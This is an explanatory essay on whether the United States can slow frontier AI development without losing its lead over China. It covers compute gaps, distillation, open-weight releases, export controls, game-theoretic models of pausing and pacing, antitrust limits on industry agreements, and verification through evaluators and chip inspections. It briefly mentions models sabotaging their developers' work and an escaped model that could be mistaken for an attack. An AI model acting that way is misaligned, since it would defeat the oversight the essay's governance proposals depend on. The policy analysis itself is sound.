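According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap varying between 4 and 14 months. Lifland and colleagues put the gap at four to eight months in August 2026. In November, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

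Some measures make the lead look smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a performance difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). Analysts thought Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, could narrow the gap with the United States within weeks, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

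British and American government testers then examined K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A model can therefore come close to the leaders on general tests and still be far behind in a dangerous skill.

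The American lead in compute is much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips it probably contained. The site has about as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 chips.

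Wang estimates that the United States as a whole has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine. China mainly lacks good chips, and is closer to the United States in buildings and electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States.

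### Would China slow down too?

Lifland and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted AI development, China would need about a year to catch up. That is longer than its current lag because Chinese companies train their models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation, and use methods that American researchers discovered. With no new American models or methods to copy or steal, they would advance more slowly.

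If China took a year to make the progress it now makes in four to eight months, it would be moving at one third to two thirds of its current speed. The table shows how long a six-month American lead would last at different speeds.

| American speed | China keeps its full speed | China slows to three quarters | China slows to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 24 months | China never catches up |
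| Three quarters | 24 months | China never catches up | China never catches up |

China would probably slow less under a moderate American slowdown than under a halt, since it would still have new American models to copy. Even so, a moderate slowdown puts the American lead at much less risk. Lifland and colleagues add that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. American officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models were to do this.

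Racing may not protect the lead. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. Parrack therefore calls the lead "functionally illusory" and would use a slower pace to improve security. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and evasion of chip controls. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if rivals could no longer copy its models.

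The argument from dependence fails if Chinese developers can advance just as fast alone. The economics blogger Rohit Krishnan doubts that espionage or stolen weights explain much of China's progress (*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Strange Loop Canon). Lifland and colleagues' estimate is also a judgment, and it would look wrong if Chinese models kept improving at their usual rate while American companies released nothing new, or if a Chinese model took the lead in an important skill, since it would have had nobody to copy.

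Better Chinese hardware would be weaker evidence that Chinese companies no longer depend on American methods. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. A company can train a model on domestic chips and still copy American methods. Self-improvement could end the dependence more quickly, because a Chinese company whose model could do AI research would need less outside help.

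Some rules would slow American developers without slowing the companies that copy them. SB 27 would make a developer wait before using a new model to build a successor, but the developer could sell the model to customers in the meantime. A Chinese company could distil the model during that wait. A cap on research compute doesn't have this problem, because it delays the model itself.

### Models that anyone can download

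Moonshot posted K3's weights online soon after releasing the model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire writes that K3 is probably the best open-weight model. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

This creates a danger even if China never takes the lead. Anyone with enough chips to run an open-weight model can use it, including criminals, and no American law can recall it. Defenders currently get a few months to study a new ability in closed models before it appears in one that anyone can download. If open-weight developers depend on frontier models to make progress, slowing the frontier also slows them and preserves those months. If they don't, they will catch up and defenders will lose that time.

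Open-weight models could also weaken a waiting period. A company that had to wait nine months before using its own newest model for research might instead download a model only four months behind the frontier. Lifland and colleagues' version of the waiting period would prevent this because it covers any AI used for research, whoever trained it.

### Companies that move

Strict rules could also drive research abroad. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. OpenAI stayed, and two years later signed the EU's code of practice. Abiri (2025) cites Altman's threat in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and argues more generally that investment flows towards regulated markets.

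A company that moves away must still follow a jurisdiction's law on what it sells there, unless it gives up that market. It could more easily escape a limit that covered only research done within the jurisdiction. Moving from California to Texas would be fairly simple, but moving abroad would be much harder, because a frontier developer needs huge data centres and the government could refuse to let the chips leave the country.

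Researchers can move more easily than data centres. Wang notes that many Chinese researchers work for American companies because the pay is better and they can use more compute. A cap on research compute would remove part of that attraction, though these researchers would have even less compute in China.

### Limiting China's chips

Export controls slow the country that is behind and don't require its consent. The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

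The main limit on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

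American chip sales could increase China's computing power faster than Chinese factories could. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. American Action Forum describes several bills meant to close gaps in US export controls, including the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act.

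The United States' lead in compute determines how much it can slow down without falling behind. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, if the Chinese company used half its compute for research, the American company could match its speed by using 14% of its own. At the 5% that Lifland and colleagues' floors would allow, the American company's research would be about 60% as fast as the Chinese company's.

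With its advantage in compute, the United States can therefore slow down substantially without losing its lead, but it can't keep the strictest limits in place indefinitely. It would have less room to slow down if China pooled its chips in a single project while American companies stayed separate, one of the objections Parrack considers.

### What light rules cost

Much of the public argument about China has concerned milder rules. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He noted that two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. Spending $25 million on such tests would add a thousandth to the $25 billion or more that he expected the next big model to cost. People at AI companies told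 him that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the total to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for future rules.

Alexander put the American advantage in compute at ten to one, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Raising training costs by 2% would reduce that advantage to 9.8 to one, shortening the lead by three to six days. He thinks chip exports matter far more. He cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If the United States also sold China some of its better chips, that ratio could fall to 1.7.

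Krishnan accepts most of these points but thinks Alexander left out the largest burden. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees (2.5%) work in its legal department, and Krishnan believes they slow the company by far more than 2.5%. Safety reviews could similarly make a whole research team slower to try new ideas. Krishnan also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008.

Krishnan doesn't estimate the friction, but it could easily outweigh the money. If it slowed research by 10%, a developer would lose more than a month every year. A slowdown that small would be hard to detect in Epoch AI's index, so the available data can't settle the argument. He grants that Facebook's lawyers may prevent enough harm to justify the delay, and he thinks most of the rules proposed when he wrote did not yet threaten the American lead.

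Neither writer was estimating the effect of a pause or a strict limit on research. Alexander points out that most people who want a pause want other countries to pause too. Lifland and colleagues' floors would cut research speed by about two thirds, which would put a developer about eight months behind after a year. That is as long as the entire American lead on their highest estimate, so the 1–2% figure can't be used to defend a tight cap under SB 27.

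Alexander accepted that competition with China would be a relevant objection to rules that slowed American AI substantially. He thought such rules might not come until China had solved its chip shortage, probably in the 2030s. California's lawmakers proposed their rules while the shortage was still severe, when a slowdown posed less risk to the American lead.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

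Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. This belief assumes that a lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that being ahead makes the country more secure. Abiri rejects all three. When two countries drop their safeguards for fear of each other, both are exposed to the same dangers, which Abiri calls mutually assured deregulation.

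Abiri challenges the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a lead shrinks that quickly, it isn't worth much sacrifice. But the same fact also supports the case against slowing down, since a country that did so could lose its lead just as quickly.

On the second assumption, Abiri draws largely on environmental rules, which have had small effects on competitiveness and have sometimes encouraged better technology. This is a reasonable defence of testing and reporting, but not of a cap on research, because a cap is meant to slow capability research and would fail if it didn't.

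Abiri's case against the third assumption is stronger. Without safeguards, AI could make cyberattacks easier in the near term and put biological weapons within reach of small groups later. In the long term, a country might build AI that it couldn't control. Building such AI first wouldn't protect the country from it, and may bring the danger sooner.

### When a country would choose to pause

The objection also assumes that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that this depends on how much governments fear losing control of AI. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

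In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause and make it safe. The winner gets 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. There is a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses C instead, but only if the winner raced. Two equally capable states have even odds of winning if they make the same choice. If only one races, it wins 82% of the time, assuming fairly little uncertainty about the technology. The table gives one state's average payoff.

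| Size of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The best choice changes at 1.6 and again at 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause too. If losing the race safely were worth half as much as winning it, the two values would fall to 0.3 and 3.9, so less hostile relations make a pause easier.

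The model's formulas also cover the case where one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C exceeds 1.4, the leader should pause even if the rival races, because it would probably still win. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the rival races, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear. Above 3.6, the rival should pause too, so the leader can pause first and expect it to follow.

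These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, a pause makes superintelligence completely safe, and one of the two states still wins the prize afterwards. The states choose only once and care equally about catastrophe. If a pause took just as long but removed only part of the danger, governments would need to fear catastrophe more before choosing it.

The leaders act on how large they believe C to be. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, new government safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI. But Trump revoked that order, and in September 2026 he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If he believes this, he sees a large prize in winning and has little reason to pause.

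China's intentions are harder to judge. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, has announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in reaching superintelligence. Alexander thinks China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and would rather put slightly older AI into factories and weapons. Krishnan replies that they could change their minds quickly, and that the founder of DeepSeek already believes in it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and warn that an American sprint could provoke it to start.

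## Can rivals agree to slow down together?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask when two firms can both manage to stop, given that each would stop if the other did.

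### When each would stop if the other did

In their model, two firms develop a technology, and each can stop for good at any time. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can strike only while at least one firm is still developing. If its rival stands still, a firm should stop as soon as

∂ log π / ∂t ≤ λ,

where π is its profit, t is its own level of technology and λ is the hazard. In words, it should stop once the rate at which more development would raise its profit is no higher than the rate at which development risks losing everything. If progress raises profit at a rate of 50% a year, the firm continues at a hazard of 0.3 a year and stops at 0.6.

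If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue.

The table uses the paper's example to show what happens when news travels more slowly. A firm's own progress raises its profit at 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at 25% a year. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which means a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Firms discount the future at 10%.

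| What happens | Value to the firm, in years of its current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops, and the firm races until it notices, after six months on average | 8.1 |
| The firm stops, and the rival races until it notices, after six months on average | 6.3 |
| Both race forever | 1.2 |
| The firm stops and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Stopping first is much better for a firm than an endless race, but stopping second is better still, so each firm is tempted to wait for the other. If firms quickly notice when a rival stops, they race only slightly past the point where they should stop. If they notice very slowly, they may never stop, because a firm that stopped would probably suffer the disaster before its rival noticed. In this example, the news would have to take more than 15 years on average to prevent them from ever stopping. Slow detection is therefore a weak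 obstacle as long as each firm is certain that its rival would stop on hearing the news.

### Low trust, and why faster detection can hurt

Trust matters more. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be unwilling to stop, whatever it learns. The firms can both stop on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. The table shows how confident a firm must be that its rival is willing to stop, using the same numbers as before.

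| Average time to notice a stop | Trust needed to stop together on an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% |
| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% |

Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep, because a firm can ignore the date and keep developing until it sees that its rival has stopped. The sooner it would find out, the less it risks by waiting, but if both firms wait, neither stops.

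In the model, two firms with 8.3% trust could therefore stop together if detection took four years. At two years they would race until disaster struck, and at six months each would be willing to stop first. Cooperation breaks down when the delay falls below about 2.3 years and becomes possible again at about seven months. Greater openness would thus help if it shortened the delay a lot, but could do harm if it shortened it only a little.

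The levels of trust in the table are low because cooperation is so attractive in this example, where racing almost certainly leads to disaster and stopping removes all danger. With 50% trust and a six-month delay, the chance that two willing firms would race forever is at most 0.7%.

Stopping looks less attractive if existing models stay dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm then compares the growth of its profit with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is how fast it is rising, and r is the discount rate. If r is 0.1 and the hazard rises by 0.05 a year, a firm facing a hazard of 0.1 stops when its profit would grow by less than 25% a year. At a hazard of 0.9, it stops only when growth would be below 5%, because the existing danger leaves it little expected future profit to lose. An agreement would therefore be easier to reach before dangerous models are in wide use.

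### Going slower without stopping

Company leaders mostly want pacing, not a permanent stop. The same two economists model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), where firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Firms are safe while their models stay within what safety researchers can handle, and they face a hazard when the more advanced firm goes beyond it. Pacing means both firms advance at speed g, staying at the limit of what is safe.

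If α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, the outcome depends on the hazard as follows:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level at the edge of safety cannot keep pacing, because racing pays better even if both do it.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

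A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of α. When both firms slow down, each gives up only α − β, because it also gains from its rival's slower progress. With the same profit rates as before and safety work advancing half as fast as full-speed development, the boundaries are hazards of 0.125 and 0.25 a year. If safety work advances at 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.025 and 0.05. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because the firms give up less by waiting for it.

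In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. An agreement could help even without penalties, because once each firm expects the other to pace, it does best by pacing too. This is a good argument for letting companies talk. It is also an argument for talking early, because a leader whose models are already far beyond what is safe won't wait for safety research to catch up.

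Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide a new AI model until release can race for months before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built. The delay firms can tolerate depends on how dangerous the race is. With safety work at half speed and a discount rate of 30%, the model's formulas give a limit of about four and a half years at a hazard of 0.2, but less than three months at 0.13. Companies often use AI models internally for months before release, so a moderately dangerous race could be impossible to slow without some view of those internal models.

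The model optimistically assumes that both firms know exactly where the edge of safety is. Real companies disagree about that, and each has a reason to place it just beyond its own latest AI system. On the other hand, the firms in the model care only about profits. Leaders who also fear for their own lives and everyone else's should find pacing easier to accept.

### Punishing only broken promises

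An agreement might also include penalties. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han and colleagues limit penalties to firms that break a voluntary pledge, so that firms can still take risks when that benefits them all. The pledge takes effect only if both firms sign, so a firm that signs can still work unsafely if its rival refuses.

The race described earlier, with a prize worth 100 per round and unsafe work 1.5 times as fast as safe work, shows why this works. If both firms sign, each earns 50. If either refuses, both work unsafely and each earns 75(1 − p), where p is the chance of disaster. At a 60% risk, both firms sign, because refusing brings in 30 now that the rival no longer stays safe while the refuser runs ahead. At a 20% risk, refusing brings in 60, so both stay out of the pledge and work unsafely. They sign whenever p is above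 one third, which is exactly when both are better off working safely, so the regulator doesn't need to know p.

The sanction has to make cheating pointless. In the paper's main example, it cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 steps a round to 0.5, so an honest firm finishes first. If the honest firm has to impose the sanction itself and this slows it by 0.3 steps a round, it still wins. If it slows by a full step, it stops moving, and some firms start to cheat. Having an outside body impose the sanction avoids this problem.

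The scheme is less suitable for catastrophes because it relies on firms to judge when safety is worth it, and they will refuse too often if most of the harm would fall on others. It also covers only pairs of firms. With five developers, one refusal could release the other four from their promises.

Nothing in force matches it closely. The White House Accord includes a pledge but no penalty for breaking it. California punishes a company that breaks its own published safety framework, but the company's duties don't depend on what its rivals promise.

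### Why an agreement might be illegal

A promise to slow down if a rival does the same is an agreement between competitors, so it could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and slower improvement can hurt customers much as higher prices do. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a Justice Department case accusing them of agreeing to delay pollution controls. A good motive may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was needed to prevent unsafe buildings.

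Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay the day it appeared (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July letter, whose signatories mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

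Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. This looks like the complaint's main weakness, because the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed on anything. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage more specific promises, such as that no company will start a training run before a set date.

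Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem, writing that the government need not take part in talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both could be right, because companies can probably share methods for detecting sabotage by a model without much legal risk, but a joint limit on how fast they improve their products is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

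The request had little support in Washington. Senator Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than Amodei's narrow waiver. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the leading companies want to keep smaller rivals out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

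Companies may be able to cooperate on safety without an antitrust exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether existing law allows competitors to do this or regulators need to issue clearer guidance. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a company can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement.

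Guidance has the advantage that regulators can limit it to particular kinds of cooperation and change it later. But it doesn't stop customers from suing, and those who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses. Guidance may therefore be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but not for a joint limit on the speed of development. A waiver in the United States wouldn't protect companies from antitrust law abroad, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

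Companies have two ways around the problem. Each can slow down independently and watch whether the others follow, which is legal as long as they have no agreement. In the pacing model, that can be enough. But they must be careful how they announce it, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as illegal even when nobody accepted them. A law is safer, because a company that obeys a compulsory cap or waiting period hasn't agreed to anything with its rivals. A rule such as SB 27 would impose the slowdown that companies can't safely promise each other.

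### What outsiders can check

Each rival needs evidence that the others are keeping to a limit, whether it comes from law, agreement or habit. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic already uses and OpenAI has promised to use, are the most developed way to provide that evidence so far. Amodei wants them to check safety practices, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models.

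To verify pacing, evaluators would need to see when training runs start, how much compute they use and which models the researchers work with. An organisation with staff inside several companies could tell each one whether the others were complying without passing on their secrets. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators would help firms sustain pacing by shortening the time a firm can hide its progress. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. A company could sign a contract giving an outside body the right to halt a training run, and a legislature could later make such contracts compulsory.

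Governments are unlikely to let a rival's evaluators work inside their AI companies, but they might accept checks on hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use. Satellite images can be imprecise. The highest estimate for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia was about four times the lowest. Inspectors on the ground could count much more accurately, but they would still need software or special equipment to tell whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

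Small gaps in inspection also matter. Suppose a country owns two million good AI chips and inspectors account for 99% of them. The missing 20,000 could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about two weeks. That wouldn't produce a frontier model in 2026, but as methods improve, the same chips could train a more dangerous one.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. The treaty banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991, and for 13 years each kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out.

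Those inspectors had an easier task than AI inspectors would have. A missile is large, takes a factory to build and is gone once destroyed, whereas a model is easy to copy, and copying it leaves the original in place. The treaty also banned a whole class of weapons, so a single missile was proof of cheating. A pacing agreement would allow training up to a limit, so inspectors would have to measure how much took place. In this respect, a complete halt to large training runs would be easier to verify than a slower pace, although governments would find it harder to accept.

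Even good inspections don't guarantee that an agreement lasts. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel, but he also wants the United States to keep its chip export controls.

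In November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but didn't say what they were. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that, in the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

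An unwritten promise can still influence what officials do, but it is easy to deny and hard to check. In 2024 Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. None of the reported terms from 2026 limits training, delays a model or allows inspections. The most concrete result, the incident channel, could stop one government from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but neither government could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

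Lifland thinks the United States needs a real agreement with China, because its lead is much shorter than the slowdown he considers necessary. He also wants the United States to pause immediately. This resembles stopping first in *Racing to Ruin*, except that the United States could start again. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A visible pause would give China some reason to believe that the United States was serious. But Chinese officials would have to be sure that American companies weren't still training models in private, and the United States has not offered them a way to check.
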